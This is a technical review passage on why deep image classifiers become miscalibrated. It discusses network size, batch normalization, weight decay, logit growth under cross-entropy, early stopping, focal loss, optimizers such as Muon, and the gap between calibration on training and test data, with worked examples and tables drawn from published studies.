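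Calibration rankings did not carry over between datasets, which is a more serious difficulty for any general claim about size. Tao and colleagues ranked the same architectures by ECE on each dataset. The CIFAR-10 ranking correlated little with the CIFAR-100 ranking, although the photographs are very similar, and not at all with the ranking on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was negative. The 2017 depth and width experiments used only CIFAR-100. However, the two studies cover partly different ranges, because the architectures Tao and colleagues ranked have at most 64 filters per layer, while Guo and colleagues were concerned with an era of networks that had hundreds.

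Theory also gives little reason to expect a steady trend. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-class model simple enough to solve exactly. Its hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. They found that as the number of hidden units grew, calibration followed a curve similar to double descent, the pattern in which a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model becomes larger. This happened even with the best amount of regularization at each size.

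Capacity also changes how a network responds to regularization. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) reports experiments with fully connected networks on both CIFAR datasets. One series varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units at a fixed depth, and another varied the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers at a fixed width. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, lowered the ECE of the larger networks but could raise that of the small ones. Blended labels discourage predictions close to 0 or 1, so this result would be expected if the large networks were overconfident and the small ones were not.

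In a more recent ablation on image models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still found that calibration tended to degrade as models grew, other things being equal. The ablation also compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with one that started from DINO, a model pretrained on images without labels. The paper attributes the improvement in calibration to pretraining, not size. Comparisons between families of architectures, which differ in both size and pretraining, therefore can't isolate the effect of size.

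### Batch normalization

Batch normalization standardizes the signals inside a network during training. For each unit or filter, it subtracts the signal's mean over the current small batch of training examples, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. It makes deep networks much easier to train, and the ResNets and DenseNets of the 2010s depended on it.

Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network with and without batch normalization. The normalized version was slightly more accurate but had a higher ECE. They could not say how batch normalization affects the final predictions, and left the question to future work.

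Guo and colleagues report that the network with batch normalization was worse calibrated than the one without it at both low and high learning rates, which set the size of each training step. This counts against the explanation that batch normalization harms calibration by allowing larger steps. The explanation is plausible because Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, found that the technique helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. Without it, large steps could make the signals grow uncontrollably from layer to layer until the loss diverged.

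Another possibility is that normalization lets a network fit its training set more closely. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a direct test of this with 18- and 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Some of the training images had wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. Networks with batch normalization memorized more than networks without any normalization, whatever the share of wrong labels.

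So did networks with group, instance or layer normalization, which take their averages within a single example. The effect therefore does not require mixing examples in a batch. This evidence concerns memorization and is only indirectly linked to the ECE, but it makes it plausible that batch normalization harmed calibration in 2017 in the same way that depth and width did, by making the training labels easier to fit.

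The effect of batch normalization on calibration also depends on where the layer is placed. *Improving Model Accuracy for Imbalanced Image Classification Tasks* (2020) tests an additional batch normalization layer just before the softmax. On images labelled healthy or unhealthy, the network with this layer had a much lower ECE than the same network without it, whereas in the 2017 experiments batch normalization made calibration worse.

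Batch normalization at the end of the network acts on the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and tends to keep them close together. This is probably why the network's probabilities levelled off around 0.5 instead of approaching 0 or 1. Normalization in an earlier layer doesn't have this effect, because the layers after it can still enlarge the differences between logits. The 2017 experiment therefore doesn't show that batch normalization makes networks overconfident wherever it is placed.

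### Weight decay

Weight decay discourages large weights. In its usual form it adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\text{training objective} = \text{average cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i^2$$

where the $w_i$ are the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ before it applies the usual update. Large logits need large weights, at least in the last layer, so weight decay works against the growth of confidence.

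Weight decay was once the main form of regularization for neural networks. But batch normalization also seemed to regularize networks, and some results suggested that normalized networks generalized better with less weight decay. According to Guo and colleagues, the best ImageNet models of 2015 used an order of magnitude less weight decay than the models of earlier years. Because developers reduced weight decay as they adopted batch normalization, some of the miscalibration associated with batch normalization may have come from the lower weight decay.

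Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with different strengths of weight decay. The only other regularization was batch normalization and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Classification error was lowest at an intermediate strength, but the ECE kept falling well beyond it. The ECE rose slightly at the strongest setting, possibly because so much weight decay interfered with the optimization. A developer who chooses the strength by accuracy will therefore use too little weight decay for the best calibration.

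This is the 2017 finding with the best later support. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared networks trained without weight decay to networks trained with a weight decay strength chosen by cross-entropy on held-out data. They used four very different tasks, each with its own kind of network. The table gives single-network test results in per cent, averaged over repeated runs.

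| Task and network | Error without | Error with | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), Wide ResNet | 8.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Chemical compounds (NCI1), graph network | 19.0 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| Forest types (Covertype), fully connected network | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| News articles (AG News), recurrent network | 12.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

Weight decay cut the ECE by more than half in every case. Choosing its strength by held-out cross-entropy somewhat favours this result, because cross-entropy rewards calibration. But the improvement did not depend on better accuracy, since on the chemical compounds and the forest data, the networks with weight decay were better calibrated despite making slightly more errors.

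Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried the strength that worked best for an ensemble of networks, which was a little lower for the graph network. At that setting, a single graph network's error fell from 20.1% to 19.3%, but its ECE rose from 4.2% to 5.1%. Guo and colleagues saw the same conflict between accuracy and calibration in their ResNet.

Without weight decay, the forest network had the lowest ECE, at below 1%, and the graph network had by far the highest. The forest network learned from about 465,000 cases with 54 features each, while the graph network learned from only about 3,300 compounds. This difference fits the theoretical argument that training loss is a better guide to test loss when data are plentiful. The other two tasks don't fit it, because the news network had a higher ECE than the CIFAR-10 network despite training on 120,000 articles, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs.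 Each task also used a different architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

If weight decay works by lowering confidence, it should worsen calibration where confidence is already too low, as it does in some graph networks. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, and that tend to be underconfident. It reduces weight decay in the final layer only, which moves the network's representations of the different classes further apart and so raises confidence.

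Changing the weight decay of the whole network was far less effective and often reduced accuracy considerably. The paper concludes that weight decay affects confidence essentially through the final layer, which produces the logits.

Weight decay also limits how closely much larger models fit their training data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that in the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, the gap between training loss and validation loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better calibration, but the theoretical guarantees for new data depend on this gap.

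### Test loss that rises while test error falls

Guo and colleagues also tracked the test error and test cross-entropy of a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth as it trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training set, they divided the learning rate by ten, and both measures dropped immediately. The test cross-entropy then began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, but the test error fell from 29% to 27% over the same period.

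Cross-entropy can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose a network classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.8 on each, and gives the true class a probability of 0.1 on each of the other 29. Its average cross-entropy is 0.83. Later it classifies 73 images correctly with a probability of 0.97, but gives the true class only 0.01 on the other 27. Its average cross-entropy is now 1.27, and almost all of it comes from the images the network gets wrong.

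In 2017, researchers were puzzled that very large networks with little regularization could fit their training sets completely and still classify new images well, apparently without overfitting. Guo and colleagues interpreted their curves as a sign that these networks did overfit, but that overfitting harmed their probabilities rather than their predicted labels.

Another measurement supports this reading. Guo and colleagues found the temperature that would best correct the network's probabilities at each stage of training on CIFAR-100. This temperature rose throughout training, while the probabilities became steadily more concentrated on a single class. Fitting a temperature also removed much of the excess loss, lowering the test cross-entropy of a finished network of the same type from 1.12 to 0.86.

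Guo and colleagues go further and write that the network gains accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". The curves show that the two changes occurred together, but do not show that the gain in accuracy required the loss of calibration. Temperature scaling removes most of the miscalibration without reducing accuracy, which suggests that the loss was not necessary, at least once training is over. Guo and colleagues also report the pattern for only some of their miscalibrated networks.

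### Capacity or closeness of fit

Guo and colleagues state that they cannot claim causality, but their experiments are better evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks because they changed one feature in each series. The experiments can't show how each change affected calibration, since all four factors also affect how closely a network fits its training set. If a shallow and a deep network train for the same number of epochs, the deep one will usually reach a lower training loss and will have spent more of its training on images it already classified correctly. Its higher ECE could come from the depth itself or from the closer fit. Comparing networks stopped at the same training loss would help separate the two.

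The experiments do not show how the factors combine. The 110-layer ResNet became better calibrated with more weight decay, so depth alone does not determine a network's ECE. Much of the increase in ECE with depth might disappear if weight decay were tuned for each network. The experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. The depth and width results come from ResNets on one dataset, and the batch normalization result comes from one small network.

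If calibration depends on how closely a network fits its training data, other choices that affect the fit should change calibration too, even in a small network. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 200 units each on CIFAR-10, using five optimizers. With Muon, which evens out the components of each update so that no single direction dominates, the network fitted the training images so closely that its ECE on them fell almost to zero, but it was severely overconfident on test images.

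## How confidence keeps growing after the training data are fitted

As Guo and colleagues suggested, a network that already fits its training data can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Cross-entropy is zero only when the true class has a probability of exactly 1, which the softmax can't produce from finite logits. Further training therefore enlarges the logits, making the network more confident on new inputs too, including those it misclassifies. This would explain why closely fitted networks were overconfident in the 2017 experiments.

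### The gradient on a correctly classified example

For an example whose true class is $y$, the loss in terms of the logits is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} \exp(z_j)$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $\exp(z_k) / \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, which is $p_k$. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

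where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, the gradient is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). The prediction is already right, but a step against the gradient still raises the first logit and lowers the other two. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the gradient is never exactly zero.

To see what happens when all the logits grow together, multiply them by a number $c$. The loss becomes

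$$L(c) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} \exp\bigl(-c\,(z_y - z_j)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

If the network classifies the example correctly, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so the loss falls towards zero as $c$ increases. Any $c > 1$ therefore lowers the training loss of a classifier with perfect training accuracy, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) states in a theorem. If the network misclassifies the example, at least one difference is negative and the loss eventually grows without bound. Misclassified training examples therefore limit how large the logits grow, until the network classifies every training example correctly.

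A network can scale its logits by enlarging the weights of its last layer. In some networks, enlarging the weights of any layer has this effect. In a plain network with three layers of weights, no bias terms and ReLU units, which set negative signals to zero, making all weights 10% larger raises the logits by 33%. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks without weight decay on tasks such as adding two numbers modulo 113. Soon after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their weight updates pointed largely in the direction that only scales the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. These tasks are unusually easy to memorize, so the alignment may be weaker for networks trained on photographs.

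On a real computer, part of the gradient does eventually vanish. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard 32-bit code rounds the true class's gradient to zero once the other classes have a combined probability below about 0.00000006. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, this happens at about 0.004, or a confidence of 0.996. A network that misclassifies 5% of its test images can become overconfident before it reaches either limit.

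### An example with 90% test accuracy

Suppose a two-class classifier is right on every training example and on 90% of test examples, whichever class it predicts. Suppose also that the predicted class's logit exceeds the other by the same amount $m$ on every example. Its confidence is then always $1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The training loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the test loss is

$$0.9 \log(1 + e^{-m}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{m}) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m$$

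The derivative of the test loss is $0.1 - 1/(1 + e^m)$, which is zero at $m = \ln 9$, or about 2.2.

| $m$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.602 | 0.0975 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.09995 |

The classifier starts out underconfident, and the training and test losses both fall until its confidence matches its test accuracy of 0.9. After that, only the training loss continues to fall. At $m = 6$, the loss is 0.0025 on a correctly classified test example and 6.0 on a misclassified one, so larger logits barely reduce the loss on correct examples but steadily increase it on wrong ones.

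The accuracy and the refinement error, 0.325, are the same in every row. The rest of the test loss is calibration error. At $m = 6$ this is 0.28, and dividing the logits by 2.7 would remove it.

As $m$ grows, the test ECE approaches the test error of 0.1. ECE also approaches the error rate when logits vary between examples, provided they all keep growing in proportion, because confidence then approaches 1 on every input that has a single largest logit while accuracy stays the same. The 110-layer ResNet of 2017 already had an ECE on CIFAR-10 of about three quarters of its error rate.

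The growth of $m$ slows over time. If gradient descent adjusts $m$ directly in very small steps, $m$ increases at the rate $1/(1 + e^m)$, and going from 0 to $m$ takes $m + e^m - 1$ units of time. Reaching 2.2, 6 and 10 takes about 10, 408 and 22,000 units, respectively. In the long run, $m$ grows like the logarithm of the training time.

Weight decay stops the growth. If $m$ is the only weight, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2} m^2$ balances the gradient where $1/(1 + e^m) = \lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.046$, $m$ stops growing at 2.2, where the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but with $\lambda = 0.0004$ it grows to 6. The right $\lambda$ depends on the test accuracy, which can't be determined from the training loss.

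The growth in confidence also depends on the optimizer. AdamW, a widely used one, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so even tiny gradients can produce large steps. Barron and colleagues show that, after memorization, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ acts like a penalty of only $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. They trained small networks on modular addition with a corrected loss that avoids the rounding problem. The true class's lead over all the other classes combined levelled off at 17.9, close to the predicted $\ln(1/\epsilon) = 18.4$. In a similar experiment without weight decay, the lead kept rising past the predicted level. They note that such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

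### Where the weights go on separable data

A real classifier has many weights, and they don't all grow in proportion. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens in logistic regression when a flat boundary can separate the two classes in the training data without error. Write each training example as a vector $x_n$, with its sign reversed if it belongs to the negative class, so that the weights $w$ classify it correctly when $w \cdot x_n > 0$. If the step size is small enough, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

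$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that satisfies $\hat{w} \cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every example, and $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of $\hat{w}$, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. The starting point does not affect this direction.

The weights can't converge to a finite value because the gradient is not zero at any finite $w$. If $w^*$ separates the classes, a small step in its direction raises $w \cdot x_n$ for every example, which lowers every example's loss. The gradient can therefore approach zero only as the norm of the weights grows without bound.

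The direction of the weights follows from the exponential tail of the loss. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $\exp(-w \cdot x_n)$. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient, and the weights become a combination of those examples alone. This property characterizes the solution with the widest gap.

The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction of the weight vector converges only about as fast as $1/\log t$, so the boundary can keep improving long after the training loss is tiny. If $\hat{w}$ misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss grows at least as fast as $\log t$. Validation accuracy can therefore improve while the validation loss rises, for as long as training continues.

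Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularization. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If the misclassified images account for nearly all of the final validation loss, their average loss was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class.

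Soudry and colleagues write that a rising validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse". This is true of the predicted labels but not of the probabilities, because scaling all the logits down by the same factor would have lowered the loss without changing the error.

The theorem also covers more than two classes, for almost all separable datasets. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues prove it only when training adjusts a single layer and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that a similar result holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the outputs by a power of that constant. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest gap, but it may not give the widest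 gap. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends this result to networks with residual connections like those in a ResNet, but uses an exponential loss instead of cross-entropy and requires a strong form of separability.

Calibration depends less on the direction than on the growth, which can be explained without these theorems. Any optimizer that brings the average training cross-entropy close to zero must bring the probability of the true class close to 1 on nearly every training example. This also applies to Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, although it settled on a different direction from gradient descent in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues.

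A loss that reaches its minimum at finite logits doesn't push them in this way. Morosini and colleagues trained networks to minimize the squared difference between the logits and targets of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, a network that hits these targets exactly has a softmax confidence of $e/(e + 9)$, or about 0.23. The networks were severely underconfident, and their training ECE stayed high even as they fitted the data.

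### Stopping before convergence

Gradient descent usually starts from small weights, so the model's predictions are moderately confident before the logits become extreme. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that at least one point on this path gives well-calibrated probabilities.

In their setting, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and logistic regression with some unknown weights $w^*$ gives the true probability of each label. Logistic regression is therefore the right model for the data. The labels are noisy, so even $w^*$ misclassifies some examples. But the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so a flat boundary can perfectly separate the training set, including the noisy labels.

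Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the mean squared difference between each input's predicted and true probability. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which an uninformative classifier can meet. They show that this error is at most half the excess loss, which is the expected cross-entropy minus its minimum. A classifier with little excess loss must therefore have accurate probabilities.

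In the simpler version of the stopping rule, gradient descent stops at the first step where its training loss is no higher than that of $w^*$. For harder problems, in which $w^*$ may be infinitely long, the rule uses only the most important components of $w^*$ for comparison. Just before the stopping step, the weights are at most twice as long as the comparison weights, so the logits haven't had time to become extreme. With this rule, the excess loss shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

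If gradient descent runs to convergence, the weights grow without limit in a fixed direction, and the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1. Because the true probabilities are not 0 or 1, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the expected cross-entropy grows without limit.

The stopping time is an oracle choice because computing it requires $w^*$, which training is supposed to find. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. In practice, developers have to use held-out data to choose when to stop.

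Wu and colleagues also simulated a problem with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. When gradient descent was stopped at a suitable point, the expected loss and the error rate were both close to their minimum, but both rose once the classifier fitted every training label. In the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues, however, the error rate kept falling. Label noise probably explains the difference. Few CIFAR-10 photographs are ambiguous, so fitting all of them does little harm to the decision boundary, whereas a classifier that fits every label in the simulation has to fit many random ones.

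The results also suggest why early stopping and weight decay have similar effects. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $t$ gradient descent steps of size $\eta$ with the weights that minimize the loss plus a weight penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The two weight vectors differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. These ranges are wide, but they hold throughout training. Stopping earlier therefore limits the size of the logits in much the same way as a stronger penalty.

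### Which test images raise the loss

In the two-class example, misclassified inputs cause the whole rise in test loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found the same in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, much as it had in the 2017 curves. The average loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the increase came only from the misclassified ones. The test ECE also rose.

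Regrouping could explain part of the change in the two averages. When the network learns to classify a test image correctly, the image leaves the misclassified group, and the harder images that remain have a higher average loss. But regrouping can't explain why the loss over all test images also rose. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities became more concentrated for both groups, meaning the network became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

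They also sorted the training images into 25 confidence bins at four stages of training. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but its confidence kept rising, and by epoch 350 some images had moved from lower bins into the top one, as the gradient formula predicts.

To test whether weakening this pressure would help, Mukhoti and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with focal loss,

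$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. With $\gamma = 1$ and a true-class probability of 0.99, its gradient is only about 2% as large as that of cross-entropy. The networks trained with focal loss had larger last-layer weights at first. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. With $\gamma = 3$, the ECE fell from 4.4% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.5% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100, while the error rates changed by less than a percentage point.

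This supports the logit-growth explanation, but focal loss is not a proper loss. Its expected value is lowest at probabilities less extreme than the true ones, so it can overcorrect. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best temperature for the network trained with focal loss was 0.5, which means it was underconfident.

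A smaller experiment in the same paper is less convincing. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a logistic regression with two weights on 4,000 points, with 10% of the labels reversed. Cross-entropy led to larger weights than focal loss, and to a confidence above 0.9 on nearly all misclassified test points. But a model with two weights can't fit all 4,000 points when some labels are reversed, so the weights have a finite optimum. And if one label in ten is wrong at random, a confidence of about 0.9 is correct for most points, including those the model misclassifies.

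### Margins, curvature and the Muon optimizer

Morosini and colleagues connect the growth of the logits to the shape of the training loss. Their analysis uses the margin $m$, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. For a correctly classified example with $K$ classes,

$$\frac{1}{K}\, e^{-m} \le 1 - p_y \le (K - 1)\, e^{-m}$$

When a network classifies the whole training set correctly, the accuracy in every bin is 1, so the training ECE is the average of $1 - p_y$. If $Q$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training set, the training ECE lies between $Q/K$ and $(K-1)Q$. It therefore falls towards zero as the margins grow, regardless of what happens on test data.

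The same quantity limits the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss bends when the weights change. With two classes, the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 to 0.0025 at a confidence of 0.9975. Morosini and colleagues prove that the largest curvature, under a standard approximation, is at most a constant times $Q$ if the logits don't respond too strongly to changes in the weights. A flat training loss can therefore be a by-product of extreme confidence.

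The bound on the ECE also holds for test data, but it guarantees very little there. A misclassified example has a negative margin $m$, so its $e^{-m}$ is greater than 1. With ten classes and a test error of 20%, the upper bound is above 1.8, although the ECE cannot exceed 1.

Morosini and colleagues tracked ECE and curvature while training their small two-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the correlation between the two over training, averaged over four learning rates. SAM is an optimizer that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

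| Optimizer | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's near-zero training ECE to unusually large training margins. Its test ECE stayed high, so the correlation disappeared on the test data. The lower rows of the two-class example show the same situation, where the training loss is negligible and the classifier assigns its wrong predictions a probability close to 1.

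Muon did not stand out in this way when Morosini and colleagues trained a larger network, a 20-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and four optimizers. The training ECE was below 0.01 with all four, and the test ECE was 0.081 with SGD, 0.065 with Muon, 0.061 with AdamW and 0.020 with SAM. The differences between SGD, Muon and AdamW were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The test figures come from the step with the lowest validation loss, which limits how overconfident any of the networks could become.

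Morosini and colleagues attribute the high test ECE to fragile margins, which are large at the training images but shrink sharply a short distance away. They therefore added two penalties to cross-entropy. One discourages predictions that change when an adversary alters the image slightly, and the other discourages margins that change steeply with the input. The penalties lowered test ECE with all four optimizers, most with Muon, from 0.065 to 0.019. With SGD they lowered it from 0.081 to 0.056, but focal loss reached 0.029. The penalties also raised accuracy, by almost five percentage points with SGD, so part of the gain in calibration may come from making fewer mistakes.

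All of these experiments are small. Measuring curvature takes a lot of computation, so the study of training dynamics used only 5,000 training images, and the largest network was the 20-layer ResNet. Morosini and colleagues leave language models to future work.

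## The gap between calibration on training data and on test data

Muon, in the experiment by Morosini and colleagues, left a small network almost perfectly calibrated on its training images and severely overconfident on test images. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues proposed studying these two sides of calibration separately:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + \bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr|$$

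Expected calibration error (ECE) on test data is always at most the training ECE plus the calibration gap, which is the absolute difference between the two ECEs. This mirrors the usual split of test error into training error and a generalization gap. Training ECE depends on the optimization, while the calibration gap depends on how well calibration carries over to new data.

Carrell and colleagues claim, based on experiments, that networks trained with cross-entropy usually have a training ECE close to zero, even when they still misclassify many of their training images. They also claim that the gap between training and test ECE is usually no larger than the gap between training and test error. If both claims hold, a network with a training error of 5% and a test error of 8% should have a test ECE of about 3% at most.

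Carrell and colleagues state both claims informally, not as theorems. They accept that there are exceptions and don't define "most" settings or "close to zero". The claim about training ECE agrees with the theory of proper losses, under which a network near a local optimum of its training loss should be nearly calibrated on the training set, whatever its accuracy. But that argument covers only networks near a local optimum, while Carrell and colleagues report low training ECE throughout training.

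### Repeated images and fresh images

The experiments required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset with 5 million training images and 1 million test images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them. Networks trained on CIFAR-5m classify the real CIFAR-10 test photographs about as well as networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

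The main experiments used only images of cars and trucks. In one condition, a network trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times. In the other, it trained on 10,000 new images in each of 100 rounds, a million in total. The amount of training was the same in both, but only the network with repeated images could memorize them. The architectures included vision transformers, ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet, plain convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

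Carrell and colleagues followed one small vision transformer as it trained on the 10,000 repeated images. Its test ECE fell with its test error until step 608, when the network was well calibrated but still misclassified more than 20% of the test images. The test error then kept falling while the test ECE rose. By step 992, the network made most of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more. By step 4,032, its training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and most predictions were in the top confidence bin. The test ECE was then close to the test error, which is its limit when the logits keep growing.

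When trained on fresh images, the transformer kept its test ECE at about 0.05 or below over a wide range of test errors. The test ECE curves for the two conditions separated after about 500 steps. Both conditions used the same architecture, so depth, width and normalization can't explain the difference. A network that never sees an image twice in effect minimizes the expected loss, so its good calibration is also evidence for the theory of proper losses.

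Carrell and colleagues found the linear relationship between final test error and ECE by varying the number of repeated images from 500 to 10,000. The calibration gap stayed below the generalization gap throughout training in every architecture they tried, and also with ten classes and 25,000 images.

### Why the bound usually holds

Simple arithmetic explains much of this bound. Let $A$ be a network's accuracy and $C$ its average confidence. Then

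$$C_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{test}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}})}_{\text{fall in accuracy}} - \underbrace{(C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{test}})}_{\text{fall in confidence}} + \underbrace{(C_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{train}})}_{\text{training overconfidence}}$$

If training ECE is close to zero, the network's overconfidence on test data is about equal to the fall in accuracy from training to test data minus the fall in confidence. If the network is overconfident in every bin, this difference is also roughly its test ECE. The generalization gap in accuracy is then an approximate upper limit on test ECE, as long as the network is no more confident on test images than on training images, as one would expect.

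The 110-layer ResNet of 2017 had an accuracy of 72.2% and an ECE of 16.5% on the CIFAR-100 test images. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on those images was 88.7%. If its accuracy and confidence on the training images were also both close to 100%, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points between training and test images, but confidence by only about 11.

The equation also shows that a network can't always be calibrated on both datasets. For example, when the two-class classifier with 90% test accuracy reaches a confidence of 0.9, it is calibrated on the test data but underconfident by 0.1 on the training data, which it classifies without error.

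*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proves a matching lower bound in a different setting, the recalibration of language models that grade answers. If average confidence equals accuracy on one dataset, the calibration error on another is at least the accuracy gap minus the change in average confidence. So an accuracy gap suggests miscalibration only when average confidence doesn't change with it.

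The same paper constructs two cases with identical accuracy gaps, one with a calibration error of 0 and the other with an error of 1/2. This is possible because errors can cancel in an average. If a model outputs probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, the event occurs half of the time whether those probabilities are right or exactly reversed. Such a reversal is far less plausible between training and test images from the same source than between two different domains.

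### What the generalization gap accounts for

More data, data augmentation and stronger regularization all tend to reduce the generalization gap, and researchers had reported that each improves calibration. Carrell and colleagues attribute these improvements to the smaller gap. Their own experiments directly support this explanation only for the amount of data, because they used no augmentation and little or no weight decay.

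*Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) compared several types of model on three datasets and also found that larger training sets consistently lowered both error and ECE within each type. For ensembles of neural networks, the correlation between error and ECE was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.98 on the three datasets. Across all models and datasets it was 0.52, so low error is a poor guide to calibration across different types of model.

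The generalization gap may also explain why network size had inconsistent effects on calibration in the experiments of Tao and colleagues. Adding filters can widen the gap until a network fits all its training images, but adding more after that can narrow it. Carrell and colleagues list smaller models among the changes that should improve calibration, but by their own argument a smaller model helps only if it has a smaller gap.

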